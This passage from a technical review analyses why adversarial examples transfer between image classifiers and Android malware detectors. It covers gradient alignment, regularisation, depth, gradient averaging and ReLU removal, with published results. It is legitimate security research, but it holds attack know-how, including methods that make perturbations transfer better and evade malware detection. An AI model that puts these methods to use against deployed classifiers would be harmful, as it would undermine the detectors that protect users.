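| Fully connected, aligned with the gradient | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Fully connected, confined to one linear piece | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional, aligned with the gradient | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The transfer rate here is calculated only from examples that fooled the source network and came from images that both networks had classified correctly. Failed attacks on the source therefore cannot lower the rate, although they could in Wu and Zhu's tables.

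Tramèr and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of Android programs labelled malicious or harmless, and represented each program as 1,000 yes-or-no features. They looked for non-overlapping groups of up to ten features that changed the model's answer when flipped. On average, they found 42 such groups per program, 22 of which also fooled the target model.

Random points of length 5 in the space that the digit perturbations span misled the fully connected source 99% of the time and its target 89% of the time. For the convolutional pair, the figures were 80% and 63%. The 89% looks surprising, given that only 56% of the individual directions transferred.

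The random points probably fooled the models so often because they lay close to the gradient's direction. Mixing the perpendicular perturbations with equal weights reproduces that direction exactly. Random positive weights typically give a cosine with the gradient of around 0.8, compared with 0.2 for any single one of 25 perturbations. The weights were presumably positive, since reversing a perturbation on a nearly linear loss reverses its effect, and weights of both signs could not have fooled the source 99% of the time. The random points were therefore close to ordinary one-step examples and transferred almost as often, at 89% against 94% for the fully connected pair and 63% against 69% for the convolutional one. This makes them weaker evidence of a large shared region than the counts of separate directions.

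The second row of the table comes from a search that stayed within the one linear piece of the network containing the original image. The search found an adversarial example for 93% of images on the two-layer source. For 70% of images, however, none of its perturbations transferred, so an exactly linear neighbourhood is evidently not enough for transfer.

On the four-layer network, the same search found nothing within length 5 for any image tested, although the one-step attack always succeeded. The deeper network's linear pieces must have been much smaller, but neighbouring pieces probably had similar slopes, or a single gradient step would not have worked so reliably. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues later described a similar four-layer network as "very close to linear". One step raised its loss to 49% of the level that a strong iterative attack reached, compared with 17% to 25% for four convolutional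 networks.

This counts against the claim that deeper models are less linear near the data, because the fully connected network had one more layer of weights than the others. Under the one-step attack, the fully connected network was the best source of adversarial examples against two of the other four networks and the worst against one. The least linear network, at 17%, was the worst source against all the others. So linearity had some connection with transfer in this small group, but depth was not a good proxy for linearity.

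### How close two models' boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must be moved in a given direction before a model's classification of it changes. If the distances for two models are d₁ and d₂, the gap between their boundaries in that direction is |d₁ − d₂|. They used three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the model puts in another class. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (a classifier trained to have the widest margin between classes) and the four-layer network.

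For most pairs of models, and in all three kinds of direction, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. On MNIST, in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, the logistic regression's boundary lay about 4 units from the image, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 unit of that boundary. The main exception was the support vector machine. When it was the source model, its adversarial directions gave much larger gaps between boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the cause was the way their software combined several two-class models into one.

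For two neural networks, the average distance to the source network's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between that boundary and the target's was 0.32. The gap rose to 0.63 when the target had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Even then, the distance and the gap add up to only 2.27, so a perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries on a typical image.

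These distances help explain why examples that use the full size limit transfer better than ones that stop just past the source model's decision boundary. They also suggest a simpler explanation for transfer than overlapping subspaces. The models had learned similar boundaries in both ordinary and adversarial directions, which two accurate classifiers could do whether or not they were nearly linear.

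### Why a high count need not make a good source

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) restates the reasoning of Tramèr and colleagues about intersecting subspaces as a finding that subspaces with more perpendicular directions are more transferable. The digit experiments offer little support for a general rule. They compare two pairs of networks, and the pair with more directions had more transfer, but the source and target designs both differed between the pairs. The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of source depth, because the fully connected source was shallower than its target and there was no deeper source to compare it with.

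Having many dimensions does not by itself make two subspaces overlap. Two random 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at the origin, because their dimensions add up to less than 784. A random subspace would also be of little use to an attack. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) proved in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space usually captures about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, which is 18% for 25 dimensions out of 784. The 25 directions in the worked example capture the whole gradient because their construction starts from it.

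The linear approximation shows whose count matters. By Demontis and colleagues' formula, a step along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by ε‖g_target‖ cos θ, where cos θ is the gradient alignment. The target errs if this is at least γ_target, its own required rise. That condition is the same as

cos θ ≥ γ_target ÷ (ε‖g_target‖) = 1/√k_target,

where k_target is the target's count before rounding. A target with 25 directions errs if the gradient alignment is at least 0.2, and one with 100 directions errs if it is at least 0.1. The source's count does not appear.

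In this approximation, having many adversarial directions makes a model an easier target but not a better source. The number of directions in the source would matter if researchers picked adversarial examples at random from all those that fool it. But gradient attacks pick a particular direction, and transfer depends on whether the target is also vulnerable in that direction. This seriously weakens the claim that adversarial examples from deep models transfer badly because those models' adversarial regions are narrow.

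The other claim, that less linear models have narrower regions, does not follow from the count either. The count grows with the square of the gradient's size, so a model may have more adversarial directions if it is complex in the sense of having large input gradients, as weakly regularised models often are. But gradient size also depends on the scale of the outputs, which does not affect where the boundary lies. Dohmatob and colleagues avoid this problem by using the margin, their term for the ratio of the output to the size of its gradient. A linear classifier can have no adversarial directions at one image and hundreds at another, depending only on the margin and the limit on perturbation size.

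### Attacks confined to random subspaces

Another way to study dimension is to restrict the attack. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran iterative attacks that could alter an image only within a randomly chosen subspace. In some tests, this meant changing only a random subset of the pixel values. In the ImageNet tests, they attacked a 50-layer ResNet using 10,000 photographs, each with 150,528 values. The success rate fell markedly only when the attack could use less than about 10% of the dimensions.

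They found that success depended almost entirely on a single combination of the size limit and the share s of dimensions available:

- ε · s when the limit applies to each pixel (the max norm)
- ε · √s when the limit applies to the Euclidean length.

An attack that can change only a quarter of the pixel values therefore needs four times the per-pixel limit, or twice the Euclidean length, to succeed as often as one that can change them all.

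A linear classifier behaves in the same way. Perturbing a random quarter of the pixels can change its score by about a quarter of the largest possible amount under the max norm, and by about half under the Euclidean norm, where the largest possible change is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Godfrey and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small convolutional network on MNIST and a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

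A 50-layer network follows a rule derived for a linear classifier, which counts against any strong version of the claim that depth makes networks too nonlinear for such a rule to apply. But the three networks were trained on different data, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth. It also measured success only on the attacked model, not transfer to other models.

Differences in image size make it hard to compare counts of adversarial directions across data sets. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples became easier to construct in diverse architectures as the number of input dimensions grew. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. A higher count on photographs than on digits would therefore not show that the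 photograph classifier was more linear.

### Number and extent on a curved surface

The number of adversarial directions is different from their extent, the distance over which each one keeps causing wrong answers. On a flat loss surface, a direction that works at length 5 also works at length 10, but on a curved surface the loss may level off before it has risen by the required amount, or it may rise and then fall again.

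Suppose that the surface in the earlier example bends downwards equally in every direction, so that a step of length t loses ct²/2 of its expected gain, where c is the curvature. The requirement at full length becomes ε‖g‖/√k − cε²/2 ≥ γ, and the count is

k = ⌊(ε‖g‖ ÷ (γ + cε²/2))²⌋.

With c = 0.08, the loss term is 0.08 × 25 ÷ 2 = 1, and the count falls from 25 to 6. A step straight along the gradient still raises the loss by 5 − 1 = 4, four times the required amount. Moderate curvature can therefore remove most of the slanting directions while barely affecting the attack that researchers actually use. A larger gradient can offset the curvature, and doubling ‖g‖ brings the count back to 25.

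Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues observed a much more severe case in Inception v3, an ImageNet network. They compared an ordinary copy with one adversarially trained on one-step examples. The adversarially trained copy had a larger average input gradient, 0.17 against 0.10, which would give it nearly three times as many directions, other things being equal. They extended the counting method to the max norm and searched for up to 100 directions at each of 500 photographs. The ordinary network had more than 50 at 30% of the photographs. At the larger size limits, the adversarially trained network had no directions aligned with the gradient at about 80% of the photographs, but 90 or more at most of the rest.

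The network's loss surface was sharply curved close to the images. A one-step attack raised its loss to only 7% of the level that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% for the ordinary copy. But the network was still easy to fool. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient raised its error rate on its own adversarial examples from 26.6% to 64.8%. The count of adversarial directions was low because the gradient at the original image was a poor guide to adversarial inputs, not because such inputs were rare.

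The two copies of Inception v3 have the same depth, but their adversarial examples transferred at different rates. The target, Inception ResNet v2, misclassifies 19.6% of unaltered photographs. One-step examples from the ordinary copy raised the target's error rate to 38.0%, and those from the adversarially trained copy raised it to 30.8%. Adding the random step lowered these rates to 35.7% and 23.0%. Although the random step exposed many more errors in the adversarially trained copy, few of the resulting examples also fooled the target.

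The newest measurements follow the boundary itself rather than rely on a linear approximation. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changes a network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They found 50 perpendicular directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. On a normally trained network, a step of length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 1.9% in the first direction and 10.5% in the tenth. A step of length 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero in each of the first ten.

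Finding so many directions with this method suggests nonlinearity, because the search uses up the steepest direction first, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' construction shares the gradient equally among the directions. With a single flat boundary, the first perturbation would point straight at the boundary, and every step perpendicular to that perturbation would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. A linear model with ten classes has nine such boundaries around an image, so an exact search that ignored the limits on pixel values would find at most nine directions. Most of the 50 must come from imprecision in the search or from curved boundaries, since a boundary that curves around an image like a shell is close to it in many perpendicular directions.

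Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random directions within each subspace to see whether the boundary stays close between the perpendicular axes. It usually did, but was sometimes much farther away. These distances cover only the directions that met a boundary before any pixel left its valid range. For the normally trained network, that could be as few as 40% of them. The evidence for large, continuous adversarial regions is therefore less complete than the count of 50 suggests.

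Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and more distant. With perturbations of length 0.5, the adversarially trained network still classified 65.4% of images correctly in the first direction and 87.2% in the tenth. If less linear models had narrower adversarial regions, the network with flatter boundaries should have had wider regions, but its regions were narrower. The explanation needs some form of linearity that goes with wider regions, and boundary flatness did not, though the curvature of a boundary is not the same as the curvature of the loss.

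The architecture made much less difference than the training method. Boundary distances were similar in a 50-layer ResNet and a WideResNet-70, which is both deeper and wider. If deeper networks strongly tended to have narrower adversarial regions, this comparison should have shown it, but two architectures are too few to rule out a modest effect of depth. Paiton and colleagues also did not test transfer.

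## Strongly and weakly regularised versions of the same model

Demontis and colleagues kept each model's design the same and changed only how strongly they regularised it, which avoided the mix of differences that comes with changing depth. Their formula for the rise in the target's loss also helps separate the effect of a simple source from that of a simple target.

### How far a transferred example raises the loss

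Let g_source and g_target be the input gradients of the two models at an image x, and let δ be a perturbation. The derivation begins by treating the target's loss as a straight slope:

J_target(x + δ) ≈ J_target(x) + δ · g_target.

The attack has access only to the source, so it picks the perturbation that would most raise the source's loss. If that loss is also a straight slope and δ may have a Euclidean length of at most ε, the best choice points along the source's gradient:

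δ = ε · g_source ÷ ‖g_source‖.

Putting this δ into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

δ · g_target = ε · (g_source · g_target) ÷ ‖g_source‖ = ε · ‖g_target‖ · cos θ,

where cos θ is the gradient alignment. Since a cosine is never more than 1, the rise is at most ε‖g_target‖, which is what a direct attack on the target would achieve. The size of the source's gradient cancels out, and only its direction matters.

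For example, take an image with two pixels and a target whose gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The limit ε is 0.5, and the target makes an error once its loss has risen by 2. A direct attack would raise the loss by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Two possible sources give these results:

| Source | Input gradient | Size of gradient | Alignment with target | Rise in target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 | 2.4 |
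| B | (12, −5) | 13 | 16 ÷ (13 × 5) = 0.25 | 0.6 |

Only the example from source A fools the target, although source B has a much larger gradient. If stronger regularisation halved the target's gradient and the required rise stayed at 2, the example from source A would fail too, because it would produce a rise of only 1.2.

On a curved loss surface, the true rise may be larger or smaller. *TRS* (2021) derives lower and upper bounds on transfer that allow for curvature. The gap between the bounds narrows as the models become smoother, so gradient alignment should predict transfer best among smooth models.

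### Three measures

Demontis and colleagues use three measures to predict transfer: the size of the target's input gradient, the source's loss variance, and the alignment between the two models' gradients. Loss variance does not appear in the derivation. It is meant to detect sources whose loss has peaks that retraining would move.

Loss variance depends on the scale of the model's outputs, which is one of its weaknesses. With the loss used in these experiments, multiplying a source's outputs by ten multiplies its loss variance by a hundred but leaves the direction of its gradient unchanged. Strong regularisation shrinks a model's weights, so it can lower the variance without making the model a better source of adversarial examples.

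### Digits and Android programs

The first experiment used only the eights and nines from MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, Demontis and colleagues trained the targets on 5,900 images and the sources on a separate 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images. They used an iterative attack that ran until the loss stopped rising, which avoided the bias towards linear sources that a one-step attack would introduce.

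They trained weakly and strongly regularised versions of five kinds of source model. Three were linear: a support vector machine (SVM), a logistic regression and a ridge classifier, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The others were an SVM with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, and a neural network. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, served only as targets because they have no gradient for an attack to follow.

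The second experiment used the DREBIN collection of Android programs. The attack could add up to 30 of 5,000 possible features to a malicious program but could not remove any, since removing code might break the program. The transfer rate was the share of 1,000 modified malicious programs that the target classified as harmless.

These are the average transfer rates over all twelve targets, in per cent, for digit perturbations of length 2 and for 30 added features:

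| Source | Digits: weakly regularised | Digits: strongly regularised | Android: weakly regularised | Android: strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22 | 69 | 43 | 62 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 51 | 53 | 64 |
| Ridge classifier | 21 | 43 | 25 | 44 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 57 | 68 | 51 | 62 |
| Neural network | 56 | 66 | 58 | 62 |

The strongly regularised version was the better source in all ten comparisons. The size of the advantage is not comparable across rows, because the penalty differed by a factor of 10,000 between the two linear SVMs and only 10 between the two logistic regressions. The advantage also depends on the size limit. With only five or ten added features, the two neural networks had equal transfer rates on Android programs.

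For each kind of source, a binomial test checked whether the strongly regularised version transferred better consistently across ten repetitions. For the digits at a perturbation length of 1, every p-value was below 0.01, which means that the strongly regularised version transferred better in all ten. For Android programs with 30 added features, the logistic regression and the neural network had p-values of 0.02, which corresponds to nine repetitions out of ten. The advantage was consistent but sometimes small. For the neural networks at length 1, the average transfer rate was 21% for the strongly regularised version and 19% for the weakly regularised one.

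Including the random forests makes the digit sources look more alike than they are. Perturbations of length 2 gave the forests error rates of 47% to 57% whatever the source. In one tree, Demontis and colleagues found a rule that classified a digit as an eight if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an almost invisible change could reverse the classification. Without the forests, the average transfer rates are about 17% and 72% for the two linear SVMs, and 57% and 68% for the two neural networks.

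The transfer rates for Android programs may be higher than they would be in practice. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) notes that the Android models all used the same features. It found relatively little transfer between three detectors that used different features, and gives this difference as a main reason.

### Why a simple source can beat a matching one

In the digit results, adversarial examples from a strongly regularised linear SVM transferred better to a weakly regularised one than examples from a model trained in the same way as the target did. Examples from the strongly regularised SVM caused errors 80% of the time, compared with 27% for examples from another weakly regularised SVM trained on different digits.

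Gradient alignment follows the same pattern. The average alignment was 0.14 between two weakly regularised SVMs, 0.88 between two strongly regularised ones, and 0.32 between a strongly regularised source and a weakly regularised target.

Random variation between training samples can account for these numbers. Suppose that each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all the models and a part peculiar to its own training sample, and that the peculiar parts are perpendicular to the common part and to one another. Let a be the cosine between a strongly regularised model's gradient and the common part, and let b be the same cosine for a weakly regularised model. The alignments should then be

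- a² between two strongly regularised models
- b² between two weakly regularised models
- a · b between one of each.

For the linear SVMs, a² = 0.88 and b² = 0.14, so a · b should be √(0.88 × 0.14) = 0.35. The measured alignments were 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which model was the source. The same calculation comes within 0.05 of the measured alignment for the other four kinds of model. Because a is larger than b, the strongly regularised source is better aligned with either target.

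This explanation does not depend on curvature. The linear SVM, logistic regression and ridge classifier have flat decision boundaries at any strength of regularisation, and the loss that the attack maximises is linear, with no local maxima. Yet the largest differences in transfer between digit sources occur among these models. Even a linear source can therefore transfer badly if its gradient depends too heavily on its particular training data.

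The calculation overestimates the alignment between a strongly and a weakly regularised linear SVM on Android programs, predicting 0.38 when the measured values were 0.13 and 0.17. Regularisation seems to have changed which features the SVM relied on, as well as reducing the noise in its gradient. In this case, a source with the same regularisation as the target could do better. With ten added features, the weakly regularised SVM misled a weakly regularised target 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the strongly regularised one. Demontis and colleagues also recommend matching the target's regularisation in poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data instead of the test inputs.

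### How well alignment predicts transfer

Across the hundred pairs of digit models, gradient alignment had a correlation of 0.99 with the similarity between the perturbations an attack found on the source and on the target. A high correlation is expected for linear models, where the two quantities are nearly the same because the perturbation is the gradient rescaled, apart from the limits on pixel values.

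A better test correlates alignment with the ratio of the error rate under a transferred attack to the error rate under a direct attack. The formula gives cos θ as the same ratio for the rise in loss. The correlation was 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for Android programs, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the hundred pairs come from only ten kinds of source and ten kinds of target.

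The evidence for loss variance is weaker. Demontis and colleagues plotted loss variance against the transfer rate, and sources with higher variance had lower transfer rates, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Loss variance is comparable only within one learning algorithm, which leaves five pairs to compare, and in each pair regularisation changed the alignment as well as the variance.

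Gradient alignment can fail to predict transfer when the perturbations are large or the loss is strongly curved. *FlyHack* (2026) measured transfer among 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system and six convolutional networks. Input gradients had an average cosine of 0.14 between fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. With a fixed limit on perturbation size, the transfer rate was 61% for the fly models and 50% for the convolutional networks. This ranking agreed with alignment, but a negative cosine should have meant almost no transfer. When the researchers scaled the perturbations to suit each source model, the ranking reversed, with rates of 15% for the fly models and 29% for the convolutional networks.

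### Simple targets

Regularisation also made models harder to fool directly. These are the error rates under direct attack, in per cent, for digit perturbations of length 1 and for five added features:

| Model attacked | Digits: weakly regularised | Digits: strongly regularised | Android: weakly regularised | Android: strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 | 19 | 98 | 27 |
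| Logistic regression | 89 | 60 | 84 | 57 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 | 83 | 99 | 34 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 17 | 10 | 49 | 17 |
| Neural network | 31 | 21 | 57 | 35 |

The strongly regularised models had smaller input gradients, as the formula suggests. Their lower error rates are better evidence of resistance than the smaller gradients, because error rates, unlike gradients, do not depend on the scale of the outputs.

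Simplicity therefore has opposite effects on the two sides of a transfer attack. The four combinations of digit neural networks show both effects, with a perturbation length of 2:

| Source | Weakly regularised target | Strongly regularised target |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly regularised | 60% | 46% |
| Strongly regularised | 67% | 58% |

The simpler source transfers better in each column, and the simpler target resists better in each row. If a researcher regularised both networks, the two effects would largely cancel, and the transfer rate would fall only from 60% to 58%. An experiment that makes both models deeper could hide an effect of depth in the same way.

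Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) had earlier found the same two effects with a different kind of regularisation, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one convolutional design on three sets of images, with and without a penalty on the squared size of the input gradient. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made on the other networks, and examples made on the penalised networks fooled all the others. The transfer tests used one-step attacks, which may have favoured the penalised networks as sources if the penalty also smoothed their loss.

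By contrast, strongly smoothing a network's activation functions made it a slightly better source of adversarial examples. Chang and colleagues replaced the sharp corner of each ReLU with a curve in a 50-layer and a 101-layer ResNet, then trained both networks further on CIFAR-10. Under an iterative attack, examples from the smoothest version of the 50-layer network lowered the 101-layer network's accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% without smoothing. But this version was also much easier to fool directly, and its own accuracy under the same kind of attack fell from 41.2% to 26.6%.

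Smoothing could cause part of that fall by giving the attack more useful gradients, without making the network any more vulnerable. However, accuracy also fell, from 15.6% to 3.6%, under an attack that uses no gradients. The claim that simple targets resist better therefore depends on what "simple" means. It held for weight and gradient penalties, but not for smoother activations.

A model's resistance to attack also does not reliably predict how good a source it will be. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong direct attack and tested one from each tenth of the ranking as a source. The correlations between resistance and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

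Adversarial training usually makes a model more resistant to attack, and it can also make the model a better or worse source of transferable adversarial examples. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that, on ImageNet, examples made on adversarially trained models lowered the accuracy of other models more than examples made on ordinary models did. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) found the same on ImageNet, with average transfer rates of 76.0% for one adversarially trained source and 44.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In its CIFAR-10 tests, however, the rates were 29.1% and 24.9% for two adversarially trained sources and 83.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

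### From regularisation to depth

All the neural networks in the digit and Android experiments had two hidden layers, so Demontis and colleagues did not test depth. Their advice to use simple source models is about regularisation, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* later disputed it for commercial services. The advice supports the depth explanation only if adding layers changes a source model in the same way as weakening its regularisation.

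Adding layers might reduce transfer by making gradients depend more on the training sample. It might also make networks vary more from seed to seed. If the gradients of separately trained networks of the same depth became less aligned as depth increased, deeper sources should transfer worse for the same reason as the weakly regularised SVMs.

A theoretical link between regularisation and depth comes from Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They consider an attack on N source models at once and define its transferability error as the gap between the average loss that its example causes across possible targets and the highest average loss that any allowed example could cause. Their upper bound on this error includes a complexity term that is itself no larger than

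(√(2 ln 2 · l) + 1) · B · T ÷ √N,

where l is the number of layers and B limits the size of the input. To find T, one takes the largest weight norm among the sources at each layer and multiplies these norms together. Weight decay makes T smaller and so tightens the bound.

Depth affects the limit both directly and through T. With T fixed, going from two layers to eight increases the limit by about 62%. The same change in depth raises T from 4 to 256 if every layer has a weight norm of 2, but lowers it from 0.81 to 0.43 if every norm is 0.9. In the second case the limit falls despite the extra layers, so regularisation could offset the effect of depth.

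A looser upper bound does not mean that transfer is worse, and with large weight norms the bound may exceed the greatest possible error and be uninformative. Yao and colleagues recommend less complex sources only where there is overfitting. They used 54 small networks with one to three hidden or convolutional layers and three strengths of weight decay, and tested the adversarial examples on a ResNet-18. They combined networks of different depths as they added sources to the attack, so those results do not isolate the effect of depth either.

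## Smoothing the gradient and removing nonlinear units

Changing a model's regularisation means retraining it, which alters its weights, gradients and adversarial region together. Two other experiments changed less. Wu and Zhu left the source network unchanged and averaged its gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guo and colleagues removed some of a network's nonlinear units, then found a way to get the same benefit without removing them. If deep networks are poor sources because their loss surfaces are rough or because they are nonlinear, these changes should raise the transfer rate.

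### How gradients shatter with depth

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied small networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually across the inputs. With 24 layers, it looked like random noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next. They call such gradients shattered.

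They explain the effect by counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active (has a positive output), and otherwise contributes nothing. In an untrained network the weights are random with an average of zero, so the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore similar only to the extent that the same paths are active for both.

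Suppose that each input activates half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. In each layer, half the units that are active for one input are then active for the other too. Over L layers, the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common is

correlation = ½ × ½ × … × ½ = 1/2^L.

Residual networks lose correlation more slowly because their skip connections, which carry a block's input past its layers, are open for every input. In each block, the skip connection adds one unit to the variance of the gradient and one to the covariance between the two inputs. The block's own layers add one unit to the variance but only half a unit to the covariance. Each block therefore multiplies the correlation by 1.5 ÷ 2 = 3/4. Batch normalisation slows the decline further by shrinking the share that each later block contributes. With 50 layers, or 50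 blocks in a residual network, the correlations are:

| Untrained network | Correlation after L layers or blocks | At L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | 0.0000000000000009 |
| Residual, without batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | 0.0000006 |
| Residual, with batch normalisation | about 1/√L | 0.14 |

The last figure comes from an approximation, and the exact product gives 0.16.

These theorems concern networks with random initial weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, and they did not study adversarial examples. The assumption about shared units is for two typical data points, but an image and its adversarial version are much closer than that. If 99% of the units active for one input were also active for the other, the same argument would give a plain 50-layer network a correlation of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. So the theorems make it plausible that depth roughens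 the gradient, but they do not show how rough a trained network's gradient is within the size limit of an attack.

The theorems only partly match the evidence on transfer. They predict rougher gradients in plain networks with batch normalisation than in residual ones, and VGG networks with batch normalisation were much worse sources than ResNets in Wu and Zhu's ImageNet tests. But they also predict that three more layers cut a plain network's gradient correlation to an eighth, and VGG-16, which has three more layers than VGG-13, was usually a slightly better source.

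### Averaging the gradient over noisy copies

Wu and Zhu suspected that rough gradients harm transfer. They reasoned that two accurate models should have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, but that each surface also has small ripples of its own. An attack that follows the source model's ripples uses up part of its size limit on changes that have little effect on the target.

To average the ripples out, they added random noise to the image m times, computed the gradient g at each noisy copy and took the mean:

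G(x) = [g(x + σξ₁) + … + g(x + σξₘ)] ÷ m.

Each ξ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise, and σ sets its strength. The result approximates the gradient of a blurred loss surface. The best σ was about 15 grey levels, because weaker noise left the ripples in place and stronger noise blurred away useful detail.

If the reasoning is right, the averaged gradient should be better aligned with the target's gradient than the ordinary gradient is. Wu and Zhu measured this alignment for one pair of networks within the VGG family and one pair from different families. In both cases it rose steadily with the number of copies but stayed at about 0.2 or less even with many copies.

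Wu and Zhu also split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into two perpendicular parts, the averaged gradient and the remainder. A small step along either part changed the ResNet's prediction. When transferred to DenseNet-121, the step along the averaged gradient still had some effect, but the step along the remainder had almost none. They illustrate this with individual images and report consistent results for other networks, but give no average.

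Wu and Zhu compared 100 ordinary steps with five steps that each averaged 20 gradients, so both attacks used 100 gradients per image. With DenseNet-121 as the source and ResNet-152 as the target, averaging raised the transfer rate from 50.1% to 80.6%. Taking fewer steps does not explain the gain, because with VGG-13 as the target, the rate was 58.7% for five ordinary steps, 62.2% for 100 ordinary steps and 82.2% for five averaged steps.

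The same experiment allows a comparison that bears directly on depth. If deeper networks have rougher gradients, averaging should help them more. These are the transfer rates for a shallower and a deeper ResNet, in per cent:

| Target | ResNet-34, ordinary | ResNet-34, averaged | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 51.5 | 76.4 | 52.5 | 81.3 |
| VGG-13 | 53.8 | 74.8 | 47.7 | 71.1 |
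| VGG-19 | 49.1 | 74.5 | 42.9 | 72.6 |

The deeper network gained two to five percentage points more against every target. Against VGG-19, its disadvantage shrank from 6.2 points to 1.9. Among the VGG sources, VGG-19 also gained more than VGG-13 against all three targets outside the VGG family. One would expect this if rough gradients caused part of the depth effect, but the differences are small, and there is again only one trained network at each depth.

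Averaging improves the direction of each step and also favours altered images that lie well inside the adversarial region, so they remain adversarial when noise moves them slightly. Consistent with this, Wu and Zhu's averaged examples survived rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that its attack, using Inception v3 as the source model, reached flatter peaks of that model's loss than the attacks it was compared with, and that its examples transferred better. However, the paper compares the peaks for only four images, and its results do not prove that flatness caused the better transfer.

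### Removing ReLUs from a trained network

Guo and colleagues tested linearity more directly. They took a VGG-19 that classified 93.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and removed every ReLU from its last two blocks. The weights and the nominal number of layers stayed the same, but everything after the third block became a single linear function.

The removal damaged the network's accuracy, so they also fine-tuned it, which means training it further from its existing weights. They made adversarial examples at each stage of this training, allowing each pixel to change by 3% of its range. The targets included a wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer than an ordinary one. These are the success rates in per cent, with "original" meaning the unmodified VGG-19:

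| Source of the gradient | One-step: original | One-step: wide ResNet | Iterative: original | Iterative: wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 64.3 |
| ReLUs removed, no fine-tuning | 45.0 | 28.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 |
| ReLUs removed, best point of fine-tuning | 82.3 | 55.4 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Original VGG-19, linear backward pass | 92.5 | 55.6 | 100.0 | 91.6 |

With the iterative attack, removing the ReLUs raised transfer to the wide ResNet by about 12 points before fine-tuning, though the resulting examples were less effective than ordinary ones against the original VGG-19. With the one-step attack, removing the ReLUs lowered transfer until fine-tuning partly repaired the network. Guo and colleagues argue that a source with poor accuracy has input gradients unlike those of its targets. It is unclear why this would hurt the one-step attack but not the iterative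 one, though the errors in direction may partly cancel over a hundred steps.

Guo and colleagues found the best point of fine-tuning by testing the examples on the targets, so the result at that point is somewhat optimistic. Transfer under the iterative attack peaked after about 80 rounds of training and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting. The fully fine-tuned network was still a better source than the original, and so was a network they trained from scratch without those ReLUs.

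Linearity alone does not ensure good transfer. Guo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the earlier, unmodified blocks frozen, so that only the linear part could adapt. Transfer improved at first but ended below that of the original network, even though the final network was more linear. They attribute this to the final network's reduced capacity to learn.

These experiments partly confirm that adversarial examples transfer better from a source model when it becomes more linear at the same depth. However, the depth stays the same only in the number of layers. The last two blocks of VGG-19 contain eight of its sixteen convolutional layers, and without ReLUs a single linear layer could replace all eight. Removing the ReLUs therefore also makes the network shallower in terms of what it can compute. The experiment supports the idea that fewer nonlinear layers make a better source, but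 it cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of linearity.

### A linear backward pass

An attack uses a network in two stages. The forward pass computes the network's answer and the loss. The backward pass, called backpropagation, computes the gradient by working from the loss back to the input and multiplying by the derivative of each layer. Guo and colleagues wanted to know which stage caused the improvement.

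For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_d, ordinary backpropagation computes

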